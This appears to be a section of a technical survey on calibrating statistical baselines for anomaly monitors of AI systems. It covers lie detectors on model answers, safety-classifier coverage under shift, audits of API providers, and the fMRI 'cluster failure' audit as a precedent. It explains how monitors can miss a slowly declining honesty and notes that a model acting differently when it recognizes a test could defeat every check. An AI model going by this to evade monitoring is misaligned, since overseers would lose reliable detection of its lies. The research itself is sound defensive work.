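Deleting the highest scores from the calibration set detects the most anomalies, but only because it also raises far more false alarms than the tester allowed. Checking the highest-scoring cases before deleting any gets most of the benefit of a clean set. People could instead label 50 random cases and calibrate only on the normal ones, but the lowest possible p-value would then be about 2%, so the detector couldn't flag anything at a 1% threshold.

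The proof for the careful method requires that reviewers check at most α(n + 1) cases, although the method worked with more on one dataset. The proof also assumes that the reviewers are right. This is harder to ensure for lies than for images, since an honest answer with a high score may look suspicious to a reviewer too. If reviewers delete such answers, the method becomes more like deleting the highest scores, and false alarms will rise.

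### Reweighting for shifted inputs

When deployed inputs differ from the calibration inputs, the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. The tester can correct for this if only the mix of inputs has changed, and an honest model would still respond to each input as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Each case gets a weight w equal to its density ratio, meaning how much more likely that input is in deployment than in calibration. The weighted p-value is

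p = (w_new + total weight of calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration cases).

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

For example, 1,000 calibration prompts include 900 prose prompts and 100 about code, but half of the deployed traffic is about code. The code prompts get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the prose prompts a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. A new code prompt has a score that 10 of the prose prompts and 8 of the code prompts exceed. Its ordinary p-value is 19/1,001, or 0.019. Its weighted p-value is

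(5 + 10 × 0.56 + 8 × 5) / (5 + 1,000) = 0.050,

because high scores are common among code prompts and code prompts are now common.

The method's support condition requires that any kind of input that can appear in deployment also had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. If the calibration set could never include a particular language, for example, reweighting the calibration data gives no information about how the detector scores text in that language.

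With the true weights, the guarantee holds on average, as the ordinary guarantee does. If the tester estimates the weights from separate data, the guarantee depends on the largest error in those estimates. Hennhöfer and Preisach cite a bound for a version of the method that controls the false discovery rate. If some estimated weights are wrong by a factor of up to γ, the false discovery rate in large batches can reach about γ² times its target. When γ is 1.5, a target of 10% could become a rate of about 22.5%.

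### A few cases can carry most of the weight

Even with the true weights, a large shift leaves the tester with little usable calibration data. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 99 calibration cases have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is 149²/2,599, or about 8.5. The heavy case largely determines every result. If a new answer has a weight of 1 and the heavy case scores at least as high, the p-value is at least 51/150, or 34%. If the new answer has a weight of 50, its p-value can't be below 50/199, or 25%, even if it scores higher than every calibration case.

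Multiplying the new answer's own weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1 can remove this lower limit. This preserves the guarantee, but the most extreme answer with a weight of 50 gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.25, so a test at 5% flags it only about a fifth of the time. Hennhöfer and Preisach propose smoothing the weighted scores into a continuous curve instead. This removes both the lower limit and the randomness, but the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples.

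Hennhöfer and Preisach also compared weighting with calibrating directly on cases from the deployed distribution. In one simulation, the calibration and deployed inputs overlapped by 50% and the tester knew the true weights. With 1,000 calibration cases, the weighted method found 23% of the anomalies and direct calibration found 56%. With 5,000 cases, the figures were 45% and 61%.

Weighting also reduced detection when the shift in inputs had no effect on the scores. Ordinary calibration would have been valid in that case, so a tester should check whether scores for normal cases have shifted before correcting for a shift in inputs. Ignoring a shift that does affect scores can raise the false discovery rate. On real data with a strong artificial shift and 1,000 calibration cases, the median rate without weights was about 2.5 times the target.

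### Weights that collapse without warning

Testers rarely know the true density ratio, so they usually estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployed ones and converting its probabilities into weights. Leong tried this on the four safety classifiers, using their embeddings, the lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers that each classifier uses to represent a prompt. For three of the four, the added classifier perfectly separated 300 calibration prompts from the new prompts. It therefore gave every calibration prompt almost no probability of being a new prompt, and all the weights fell to the minimum of 0.1 that Leong had set.

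Equal weights correct nothing, but they give the highest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300. An operator who watched only for a low effective sample size would therefore think the weighting had worked.

Leong measured coverage, the share of new prompts for which the calibrated method's set of plausible labels included the true one. The target was 90%. Before estimating the weights, Leong compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation. On public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, the weights for both models collapsed.

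The results show that compression can make the weights informative again, but they don't establish a false-alarm guarantee. Leong didn't measure whether compression restores coverage under the other kinds of shift, and Llama Guard's effective sample size after compression was about 20. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so more than the mix of inputs had changed, and the theory behind the weights doesn't cover that. The implementation also gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1 instead of its own density ratio.

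A classifier may separate two sets of prompts perfectly because the sets really do not overlap, or because it has memorized its training examples, which is easy with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred prompts. Testing it on held-out prompts helps to distinguish these explanations. Leong ran this test on one safety classifier's calibration prompts, splitting them at random into two groups so that there was no real difference to find. A classifier trained to separate the groups reached 94% accuracy on its training examples but performed at chance on the rest. If a classifier still separates held-out prompts in a real comparison, the support condition is in doubt, and compression could hide the problem by discarding the dimensions in which the prompts differ.

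Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate density ratios reliably for raw prompts because there are too many possible texts. They also estimate weights from embeddings, but replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one unusual prompt can't outweigh the whole set. On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, coverage was more reliable than with ordinary conformal prediction, especially under large shifts. But the method doesn't help when one calibration case has far more weight than the others. In the example with a single weight of 50, it could never give any answer a p-value below 25%.

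Weighting becomes even harder for tests on whole batches. *ConfHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) extends weighted p-values to batches of computer-generated molecules and notes that the same test can check for at least one outlier in a batch. If the cases are independent, the weight of a batch is the product of the weights of its cases. If each weight in a batch of 500 is 1% too high, the batch's weight is about 145 times too high.

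### How much validity is lost without exchangeability?

If a tester can't estimate weights but all the calibration scores come from a single distribution, the earlier bound of α + d on the false alarm rate still applies, where d is the total variation distance between that distribution and the true baseline.

Calibration cases often differ in how closely they resemble current traffic. Last week's answers, for example, are usually a better guide than last year's. In 2023, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved a bound for this situation. The tester gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1 before looking at the data, and gives the new case a weight of 1. The false-alarm rate is then at most

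α + Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the scores in their actual order and their joint distribution after case i and the new case are swapped. If the scores are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is 0. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the two cases' score distributions.

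Suppose the calibration data covers ten months, with 100 cases a month, and each month of age adds 0.01 to the distance from today's scores. With equal weights, the bound on extra false alarms is 11 percentage points. Halving the weight with each month of age lowers the bound to 4 points, but also reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 300.

Even a 4-point increase is large when the nominal rate is 1%, though the true increase may be much smaller because the bound has to cover the worst case. Lin and colleagues point out that testers also can't calculate the distances in practice, because they don't know the correct answers to the new questions. An auditor similarly has the new anomaly scores but doesn't know which came from honest answers.

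### Comparing each case with similar ones

A detector can meet its average false-alarm rate and still raise far too many false alarms for some users. If it flags 1% of honest answers in 90% of traffic and 41% in the other 10%, the overall rate is 5%. Separate thresholds for the two groups would help, as they might for the topics in Schwarz's tests, but a tester can't set one for every topic.

Localized p-values compare each case mainly with calibration cases that have similar inputs. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bike rentals, which peak around 8:00 and 18:00. A count that is ordinary at 8:00 could be very unusual in the middle of the night.

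Giving more weight to nearby cases doesn't by itself produce a valid p-value in finite samples, so Wu and colleagues work in two steps. For the new case and each calibration case, they first estimate where its score falls among the scores of similar cases. They then treat these local positions as new scores and compute an ordinary conformal p-value from them. For example, if a story prompt scores higher than 98% of all calibration prompts but only 70% of the other story prompts, the second step uses the 70%.

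Comparing each case only with similar ones leaves few cases per comparison. To compensate, Wu and colleagues also use the other test cases when they estimate local positions, weighting them because some may be anomalous. The p-value remains valid because the calculation treats the calibration cases and the new case symmetrically.

This method doesn't solve the problem of shifted inputs, because its proof still requires exchangeability and its guarantee for the false discovery rate requires that the distribution of inputs hasn't changed. Wu and colleagues do report that the rate stayed under control in some tests with a shift. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each kind of input. Localization should even out the false alarms, but how well depends on the number of similar cases and how the tester defines similarity.

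### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Another approach is to adjust the threshold as new data arrive. A simple rule, based on 2021 work by Gibbs and Candès, updates the threshold τ after every case:

new τ = old τ + η × (alarm − α),

where alarm is 1 if the detector flagged the case and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.01, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099 and each case without one lowers it by 0.0001.

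Adding up the updates over T cases gives

alarm rate − α = (final τ − initial τ) / (ηT).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move by much more than 1, so after 100,000 cases the alarm rate is within about 0.1 percentage points of the target. This holds for any sequence of scores, even if they aren't exchangeable.

But the rule controls the alarm rate over all cases, not the false-alarm rate. If 5% of answers become lies and all of them outscore the honest answers, a threshold that aims to flag 1% of all answers rises until the detector flags only about a fifth of the lies. To control false alarms, the tester would need to update the threshold only on answers known to be honest.

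### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adapts to mild changes in inputs but raises an alarm on other changes. It applies a betting test to a sequence of conformal p-values, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1 while the data are exchangeable. An ordinary betting test will eventually react to any lasting change, including a harmless one. WATCH uses weighted p-values, with weights that account for a change in the mix of inputs.

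A second betting test uses only the inputs. When this test detects a change, WATCH starts adapting its weights. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with simulated data for a model that predicts sepsis.

| Change | Test on inputs | Weighted test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients are somewhat younger | Detects a change | No alarm | Mild shift that the weights can handle |
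| Patients are much older than in the training data | Detects a change | Alarm | Inputs too unfamiliar for reweighting |
| A new microbe makes children sicker | Detects nothing | Alarm | Same inputs, different outcomes |

In the sepsis example, the score is the model's prediction error, so the monitor needs each patient's outcome. A monitor of anomaly scores would need good density ratios but not these outcome labels. If the weights became equal, as they did in Leong's tests, WATCH could no longer adapt and could raise an alarm on a harmless change.

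### Can adaptation hide a slow change?

The main objection to adaptive methods is that they can treat a slow fault as normal, along with harmless drift, as *The Price of Self-Calibration* found for monitors that hold their alarm rate at a target. How much change a monitor treats as normal depends on the data it compares against. In the earlier example, quality falls by 0.01 standard deviations a week, so anomaly scores rise by the same amount. The table shows week 52 at a nominal level of 1%.

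| Calibration data | Gap between new and calibration scores, in standard deviations | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First week only | 0.51 | 3.5% |
| All earlier weeks | 0.26 | 1.8% |
| Previous four weeks | 0.025 | 1.07% |
| Previous week | 0.01 | 1.03% |

A monitor that compares only with recent weeks misses almost all of the decline, while one that compares with all past weeks misses about half.

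The simplest way to keep a slow change out of the baseline is to freeze the calibration set, as Leong does. But a betting test can accumulate evidence of a change from chance errors in a frozen set, just as it can from an error in the baseline mean. Leong's version of the test raised false alarms in at most 1% of 200 unchanged streams for each classifier. Those streams were drawn at random from the same 500 scores that served as the calibration set, so the experiment couldn't reveal this problem. Adding each new case to the set after testing it solves the problem as long as the data are exchangeable, but it also mixes any slow change into the baseline.

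Weighted methods adapt only to changes in inputs, provided the weights depend only on the inputs. If answers to the same questions slowly get worse, the density ratio stays at 1, and a weighted test with a frozen calibration set still compares the new answers with the old standard. But if the tester computes weights from the monitored model's own embeddings, a change in the model can look like a change in the inputs, and the weights may then partly hide the fault. Using embeddings from a separate, fixed model would avoid this.

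When the threshold adjusts itself, a slow change shows up in the threshold instead of the alarm rate. By the formula above, the threshold's total movement divided by η is how far the number of alarms so far is above or below the target. An operator can plot the threshold over time and require a review once it has moved a set distance from its starting point. The review must then determine whether the cause was harmless, because a steady change in users' questions and a steady decline in the model's honesty can move the threshold in the same way.

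## Can a test allow for a baseline known to be slightly wrong?

A test can allow for a slightly wrong baseline if the tester can say how wrong it might be. The tester defines a neighborhood, which is the set of all distributions within a stated distance of the assumed baseline, and keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for every distribution in it. This is a composite null hypothesis, like *API-TAIL*'s list of legitimate configurations, but defined by a distance instead of a list. The protection always lowers the detection rate. The reduction may be small if the neighborhood matches the actual error, but a generic neighborhood can leave no usable threshold.

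### Two simple rules

By the earlier bound, a total variation distance of ε between the true and assumed baselines can add up to ε to the false-alarm rate. A tester who wants a realized rate of at most α must therefore set the nominal rate at

α − ε.

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the nominal rate is 4%. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, gives the same correction for conformal thresholds.

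A smaller correction wouldn't be enough, because some baseline in the neighborhood moves a share ε of ordinary scores above the threshold. If ε equals α, the nominal rate would have to be zero, so a threshold on a single score works only if the assumed baseline never reaches it. If ε is larger than α, even that threshold is unsafe. Ignoring a random share of the alarms would restore the guarantee but discard the same share of the real detections.

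The second rule uses the density ratio. If it never exceeds a ceiling of Γ, the realized rate is at most Γ times the nominal rate, so the tester uses

α/Γ.

A ceiling of 5 turns a 1% target into a nominal 0.2%, which requires at least 499 conformal calibration cases. In the earlier example of reweighting, code prompts grew fivefold, from 10% of the calibration set to half of the traffic. A ceiling of 5 covers that change without estimating the weights, provided an honest model still answers each prompt as before. It would also cover a fivefold increase in some other kind of prompt. It doesn't cover a language missing from the calibration set, for which the ratio is infinite.

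The table applies both rules to a lie detector whose scores average 0 on honest answers and 3 on lies, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

| Target rate | Detection with no allowance | Nominal rate if ε = 0.005 | Detection | Nominal rate if Γ = 5 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 4.5% | 90% | 1% | 75% |
| 1% | 75% | 0.5% | 66% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 46% | none | none | 0.02% | 29% |

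At a target false-positive rate of 5%, the total variation rule tightens the test's threshold only slightly, and the density-ratio rule tightens it more. The total variation rule gives no usable threshold at a target of 0.1%, but the density-ratio rule gives one at any target.

### What each distance permits

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, worked out worst-case conformal thresholds for f-divergences, a family of distances that average some function of the density ratio. They proved that the worst-case threshold is an ordinary threshold at a stricter nominal rate. That rate depends on the chosen divergence, its radius and α, but not on the shape of the baseline. For the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, a nominal rate a can become at most

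a + √(2ρa(1 − a)),

where ρ is the radius. The tester picks a so that this equals α. With a finite calibration set the guarantee needs a small correction, of order 1/n for n cases. If the true divergence turns out to be larger than ρ, the guarantee weakens gradually.

Wasserstein distances measure how far scores must move to turn one distribution into the other, which f-divergences do not. One version limits how far any score can move. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that the tester then adds this limit, called the radius, to the threshold, along with a margin for the finite sample.

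The more common version limits the average movement. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses this limit to bound the error in a conformal guarantee. For strict thresholds, a small average is a weak restriction because a few scores may still move a long way. In the lie detector example, the top 1% of honest scores average 2.67. If honest scores may move by 0.01 on average, that top 1% can rise by 1 on average while the rest do not move. The threshold for a 1% target would then have to rise from 2.33 to 3.67, and detection would fall from 75% to 25%.

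Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, let every score move by up to δ and then let a share ε of them move anywhere. The worst-case threshold is δ plus the ordinary threshold for a nominal rate of α − ε. Setting δ to zero gives the total variation rule, and setting ε to zero gives the largest-movement rule. As before, no useful threshold exists once ε reaches α. Aolaritei and colleagues point out that their neighborhood, unlike f-divergence neighborhoods, can include scores that calibration never produced.

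To see how much the choice of distance matters, suppose honest scores in deployment average 0.5 instead of 0. For each distance, we calculated the smallest neighborhood that contains this true baseline and the threshold that neighborhood requires for a 1% target.

| Distance | Radius needed | Threshold | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | none | none |
| Density ratio | no finite ceiling | none | none |
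| Chi-squared divergence | 0.14 | 3.41 | 34% |
| Average movement | 0.5 | 52.7 | 0% |
| Largest movement | 0.5 | 2.83 | 57% |

All five neighborhoods contain the same true baseline. Only the last one describes the error well, and recalibrating on honest answers from the new setting would achieve the same 57%. If instead 1% of deployed answers were in an unfamiliar language and had extreme scores, the largest-movement rule would fail, but the total variation rule would work at a 5% target.

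The largest-movement rule also works for tests on batch averages. In the earlier example, an assumed mean that was 0.05 standard deviations too low made a test on 10,000 scores flag an honest model almost every time. Raising the threshold for the average by 0.05 standard deviations brings the false-alarm rate back to 5%. The test then has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 0.07 standard deviations if the assumed mean is exactly right, or about 0.12 if the assumed mean is 0.05 too high.

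A tester can also treat changes in questions and answers differently. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) corrects for a new mix of inputs by reweighting, and applies the worst-case allowance only to the distribution of outcomes given the input. This should avoid a large allowance when most of the mismatch comes from changes in what users ask, though the method still needs usable weights.

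### Huber's clipped likelihood ratio

Pooling many scores creates another weakness, because a single extreme score can dominate the result. The standard method is to multiply together the likelihood ratios of all the scores. A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is under the anomaly distribution than under the baseline. If honest scores have mean 0, anomalous scores have mean 1 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio for a score x is e^(x − 0.5).

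Suppose nine uncorrupted scores all lie between −1 and 1 and add up to zero. The product of their ratios is 0.011, which strongly favors the baseline. A garbled transcript then produces a tenth score of 10. Its ratio is about 13,400, which raises the product to 148. A test that raises an alarm at 20 would reject the baseline because of one bad transcript.

In 1965, the statistician Peter Huber proposed clipping each ratio to a fixed range before multiplying. For these two bell curves and 1% contamination, we calculate a range of 0.21 to 4.85. The garbled transcript then contributes 4.85 instead of 13,400, and the product is 0.054.

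The clipping limits come from the least favorable pair of distributions. Huber defined a neighborhood around the baseline and another around the anomaly distribution, and found the pair, one from each, that is hardest to tell apart. In the least favorable baseline here, the contamination has scores above 2.08, where it looks most like an anomaly. The clipped ratio is the likelihood ratio of this pair. Huber proved that both kinds of error are most likely for this pair, so a threshold that controls them for this pair also controls them throughout the two neighborhoods.

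The neighborhoods must not overlap, so ε must be less than half the total variation distance between the original distributions. That distance is 0.38 in this example, so the method works for contamination below 19%.

### Robust e-values

Huber's test makes the best possible trade between false alarms and missed detections, but Huber didn't explain how to set its threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. Saha and Ramdas (2024) do this in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* by turning the clipped ratio into an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis.

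In the example, the clipped ratio averages 0.961 under the assumed baseline. Moving 1% of the probability can raise that average by at most 0.046, which is 1% of the gap between the clipping limits. Each clipped ratio divided by the sum, 1.008, is therefore an e-value under every baseline in the neighborhood. The tester multiplies these e-values and uses the same alarm threshold as an ordinary betting test. The same guarantee applies, even if the contamination changes over time or depends on earlier data.

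The guarantee can also cover a small error in the baseline mean, which an ordinary betting test can't tolerate in a long run. If the mean is off by 0.05 standard deviations, each score's true distribution is within 0.02 of the assumed one in total variation distance, so a robust test with ε = 0.02 keeps its guarantee however long it runs. The α − ε rule wouldn't work, because the total variation distance for a batch of 10,000 such scores is 0.99. In exchange, the robust test requires the anomaly distribution to be more than 0.04 from the baseline, which for bell curves means a shift of more than 0.1 standard deviations.

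Saha and Ramdas simulated honest scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but drew 1% of the data from a very heavy-tailed distribution centered at −1, with about half of its scores more than 10 away from that center. The robust test didn't accumulate evidence against the baseline, while the ordinary likelihood ratio fluctuated wildly. The results are averages of only ten simulations, so they illustrate the theorem but don't measure a false-alarm rate.

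In further simulations with clean anomalous data, evidence grew more slowly in the robust test than in the ordinary one, and the gap shrank as ε fell. We estimate from the growth rates that, in the example above, an ordinary test needs about 6 anomalous scores to reach 20, while the robust test needs about 7 with ε = 1% and 16 with ε = 10%.

Saha and Ramdas also extend the method to null hypotheses that contain many baselines. In principle, an auditor could put a small neighborhood around each configuration on a list like *API-TAIL*'s, to allow for providers whose settings are close to a listed configuration. The auditor would still need a probability model for the responses under every configuration, and would usually have to approximate the worst-case average numerically.

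### Testing against everything outside the neighborhood

A test built on a least favorable pair is designed for the anomaly that is hardest to detect, so it isn't tailored to anomalies that are easier to detect. It also requires the tester to specify an anomaly distribution, which an auditor looking for unknown kinds of tampering can't do.

In *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) test a total variation neighborhood against every distribution outside it. Their method is for data with a fixed number of categories. Before each observation, it estimates the current share of each category from earlier observations, divides the estimates by the baseline shares and clips the resulting ratios. The clipping limits ensure that the bet averages at most 1 for every baseline in the neighborhood, so a poor estimate slows detection but can't invalidate the false-alarm guarantee.

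A set of 10,000 simulations compared this method with the least favorable pair. The assumed baseline gave each of four categories a 25% share, with an allowance of 0.05. The data came from shares of 37%, 8%, 30% and 25%, a distance of 0.17 from that baseline.

| Test, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Average observations before an alarm |
|---|---|
| Least favorable pair | 195.3 |
| Adaptive method | 98.1 |
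| Test that knows the true shares | 52.7 |

The least favorable pair bets cautiously on the first two categories and doesn't bet on the third. It also can't exploit the second category being much rarer than in the pair's worst case. The adaptive method starts slowly while it learns the shares, then overtakes the least favorable pair. Saha and Ramdas also prove that, for very small α, no valid test can detect a fixed anomaly appreciably sooner on average than the adaptive method.

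For a lie detector, the categories could be ranges of the anomaly score. Using more ranges would reveal more kinds of change, but the test would take longer to estimate the share of scores in each. The test treats everything outside the neighborhood as an anomaly, so a harmless change larger than the radius will eventually raise an alarm.

### How many more samples does tolerance need?

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name tolerant testing. A tolerant tester must, with high probability, accept any distribution within ε₁ of the reference and reject any distribution at least ε₂ away. Either answer is acceptable for distributions in between. An ordinary identity test is the special case ε₁ = 0.

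Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, determined how many samples this takes when there are n possible outcomes. Apart from constant factors and one factor of log n, the number is

√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) × max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}.

The first term is what an ordinary test requires, and the second is what allowing for a slightly wrong baseline adds. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, which is twice the total variation distance.

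The table assumes 100,000 possible outcomes, roughly the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary, and ε₂ = 0.5. The formula above is a lower bound, and the paper's best algorithm needs n in place of n/log n. The table leaves out the constants, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Tolerated distance ε₁ | Samples, lower bound | Samples, known algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
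| 0.003 | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 4,700 | 41,000 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 101,000 |

A tolerance of about 0.003 requires almost no extra samples here. Canonne and colleagues show that, in general, a test with a tolerance of up to the smaller of 1/√n and ε₂/n^(1/4) needs the same order of samples as a test with no tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 multiplies the number of samples here by between 4 and 33.

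A tolerant test needs many more samples than an ordinary one because it has to estimate how large a difference is, which is nearly as hard as learning the whole distribution. An ordinary test only has to detect that a difference exists, and it can do this from patterns of repeated outcomes long before most outcomes have appeared even once. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) bounds the number of extra samples for properties that don't depend on how the outcomes are labeled, such as whether all outcomes are equally likely. If an ordinary test for such a property needs 1,000 samples, a tolerant one needs at most about a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

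This increase in sample size applies to tests that look for any difference among many outcomes. If a tester sorts anomaly scores into 20 ranges, the formula gives about 18 samples without tolerance and between 25 and 38 with ε₁ = 0.25. Tolerance then at most roughly doubles the number of samples, but the test can't detect changes that leave the share of scores in each range the same.

### Where does the radius come from?

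All these guarantees depend on a radius that the tester has to supply, and critics object that the tester can't estimate it from the data under test. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, note that nobody can estimate ε, the share of contaminated data, when the contamination may take any form. Some of it may look exactly like normal data, so the same sample is consistent with many values of ε. They consider Huber's test inapplicable because its clipping limits depend on ε.

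Suppose 3% of the scores don't fit the baseline. They could be harmless variation that the radius should cover, or the tampering that the auditor is looking for. If they are tampering, setting the radius from those scores would treat it as normal, as a fitted null does when a change affects many cases.

Chen and colleagues propose a test that doesn't use ε. It looks at the scores that are more likely under the baseline than under the anomaly distribution, and checks whether their share of the data is closer to the share expected under the baseline or under the anomaly distribution. In the earlier example, these are the scores below 0.5, which make up 69% of honest scores and 31% of anomalous ones. The test favors the anomaly distribution if fewer than half of the observed scores are below 0.5, and an extreme score counts no more than any other.

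Its guarantee still depends on ε. With 100 scores, the probabilities of the two kinds of error add up to at most 0.6% at 1% contamination, but the bound rises to 75% at 10% contamination, which guarantees very little. The tester must also know what the anomaly looks like, and can't choose the false-alarm rate separately.

Choosing a large radius to be safe can hide real anomalies completely. If a provider secretly answers 5% of requests with a cheaper model, the distribution of its responses is within 0.05 in total variation of what it would be without the substitution. A test that tolerates every baseline within 0.05 treats this as legitimate, however many samples it uses. The substitutions in *API-TAIL*'s main evaluation affected 10% of responses, so a radius of 0.10 would have included all of them in the null hypothesis. Total variation is a particularly bad choice for rare anomalies because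 even a small radius allows changes of any size to a small share of cases.

The best reply to the objection is that the radius can come from other data, such as the variation within the calibration set, which Cauchois and colleagues use. Applied to a detector, their procedure looks for slices of the calibration inputs that contain at least a chosen share of the cases and have unusually high scores. It then raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is acceptable in most of those slices, and calculates the corresponding radius. If each slice must contain at least a fifth of the cases, the density ratio can't exceed 5 even if all the traffic comes from one slice. The α/Γ rule would cover that case too, but it has to assume that the slice is the highest-scoring fifth. Real slices are usually less extreme, so the measured allowance is smaller.

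Cauchois and colleagues describe this way of choosing the radius as heuristic. It relies on future inputs resembling some part of the calibration set, so it can't account for kinds of input that the set lacks. They also cite evidence that harmless variation can be large. When other researchers rebuilt two standard image benchmarks following the original procedures, the published models' accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other.

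For tests on providers or whole models, the auditor can measure the variation between cases known to be honest. Suppose the auditor measures how far 19 honest endpoints are from a local copy of the model and uses the largest distance as the radius. If the next honest endpoint is exchangeable with those 19, it has a 5% chance of being farther away than all of them. A robust test with α = 5% would then flag an honest endpoint at most 10% of the time in total. Even two samples from the same model differ, so sampling error makes the measured distances too large on average. The auditor therefore needs many responses from each endpoint to avoid an inflated radius.

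We think this reply succeeds when the auditor has enough honest cases and chooses a distance that fits the way they differ. If honest endpoints mostly shift all scores together, the auditor can allow for this by limiting how far any score may move. The test can still detect a provider that replaces 5% of its responses, as long as some of the replacements score far outside the normal range. With only two or three honest endpoints, or none that resemble the suspect one, the radius is a guess. The auditor can then report how large the radius would have to be for the result to stop being significant, so that others can judge whether honest variation could be that large.

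## How can a tester check that a baseline is good enough?

The most direct check is to run the whole detector on new cases known to be normal and count the alarms. The cases must be new because the tester chose the threshold to flag the nominal share of the calibration cases. A convincing check needs thousands of normal cases from many separate sources, plus planted anomalies to show that the detector can still catch them. If no known normal cases are available, a tester can sometimes create a valid null hypothesis by making a random choice in advance. But if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, all checks run as tests can share the same error.

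### Running the test where nothing is wrong

Brain researchers ran a check like this on a very large scale. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in many small cubes of the brain, called voxels. To find regions that respond to a task, analysis software keeps the voxels that pass a preliminary threshold, such as p = 0.01. It then reports clusters of neighboring voxels that are larger than expected by chance. The baseline for cluster size comes from theory, and the nominal probability of reporting at least one false cluster in an analysis is 5%.

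Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested this baseline on resting scans of 396 healthy people, 198 in Beijing and 198 in Cambridge. They made up the timing of a task that nobody had performed, drew random groups of 20 or 40 people, and ran the full analysis in three common software packages, about 1.9 million times with different settings. With a preliminary threshold of 0.01, up to 60% of analyses reported at least one false cluster. With a threshold of 0.001, the rates were much closer to 5%, and the rates for single-voxel tests were mostly below 5%. *Cluster failure* (2016) extended the work to 3 million analyses and reached the same conclusion.

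The main error was the assumption that the correlation between two voxels falls along a bell curve as they get farther apart. Real correlations have a much longer tail, so chance produces large clusters more often than the theory predicts. A permutation test, which builds its baseline by reshuffling the data, doesn't need this assumption. It kept the false positive rate to 5% when comparing two groups, but not always when testing a single group for activity.

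Each combination of settings had 1,000 analyses, enough to measure a 5% rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. But the analyses for each site reused the same 198 people, who could form only nine separate groups of 20. The margin therefore applies to those people and that scanner, and the rate elsewhere is less certain.

### Were the resting scans really normal?

Slotnick objected in an editorial that a resting brain is still active, so resting scans were not null data. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that only activity synchronized across people could produce a false result for a group. They also pointed to an earlier test in which they used scans of similar people all doing the same task, split the people at random and compared the halves. Any difference between the halves had to be due to chance, and the false-positive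 rates were the same as on resting data.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that the method fails only at low preliminary thresholds, where its theory was never meant to be accurate. They also thought it was a mistake to give everyone the same invented timing, because any shared fluctuation that matched the timing would look like a response. When they compared two groups at the stricter threshold, the error rates were acceptable, but they had also used larger voxels. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, found that converting scans to smaller voxels lowered the p-values in all 47 of their resting scans. They worried that researchers might keep shrinking the voxels until a result became significant.

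Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (*Cluster failure revisited*, 2018) gave each person a different invented task timing, and the false-positive rates didn't fall. But they found the critics were partly right about single-group tests. At a third site, Oulu, the invented tasks often matched a signal from a large vein, so those scans weren't a clean null for these tests. Comparisons between two groups avoid this problem because a signal present in everyone cancels out.

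They also confirmed that a wrong baseline distorts the false positive rate more at lower nominal rates. Lowering the nominal rate from 5% to 1% should have removed 80% of the false positives, but it removed only 31%.

The audit measured how often the method fails, not how many published findings are false. The 2016 paper seemed to imply that all 40,000 fMRI studies were affected, but its authors corrected this. Nichols estimated in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, that about 3,500 studies had used the worst setting, and the 2018 paper put the number at about 2,500 of 23,000. Even in those studies, strong effects would probably survive a better analysis.

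### How many normal cases are enough?

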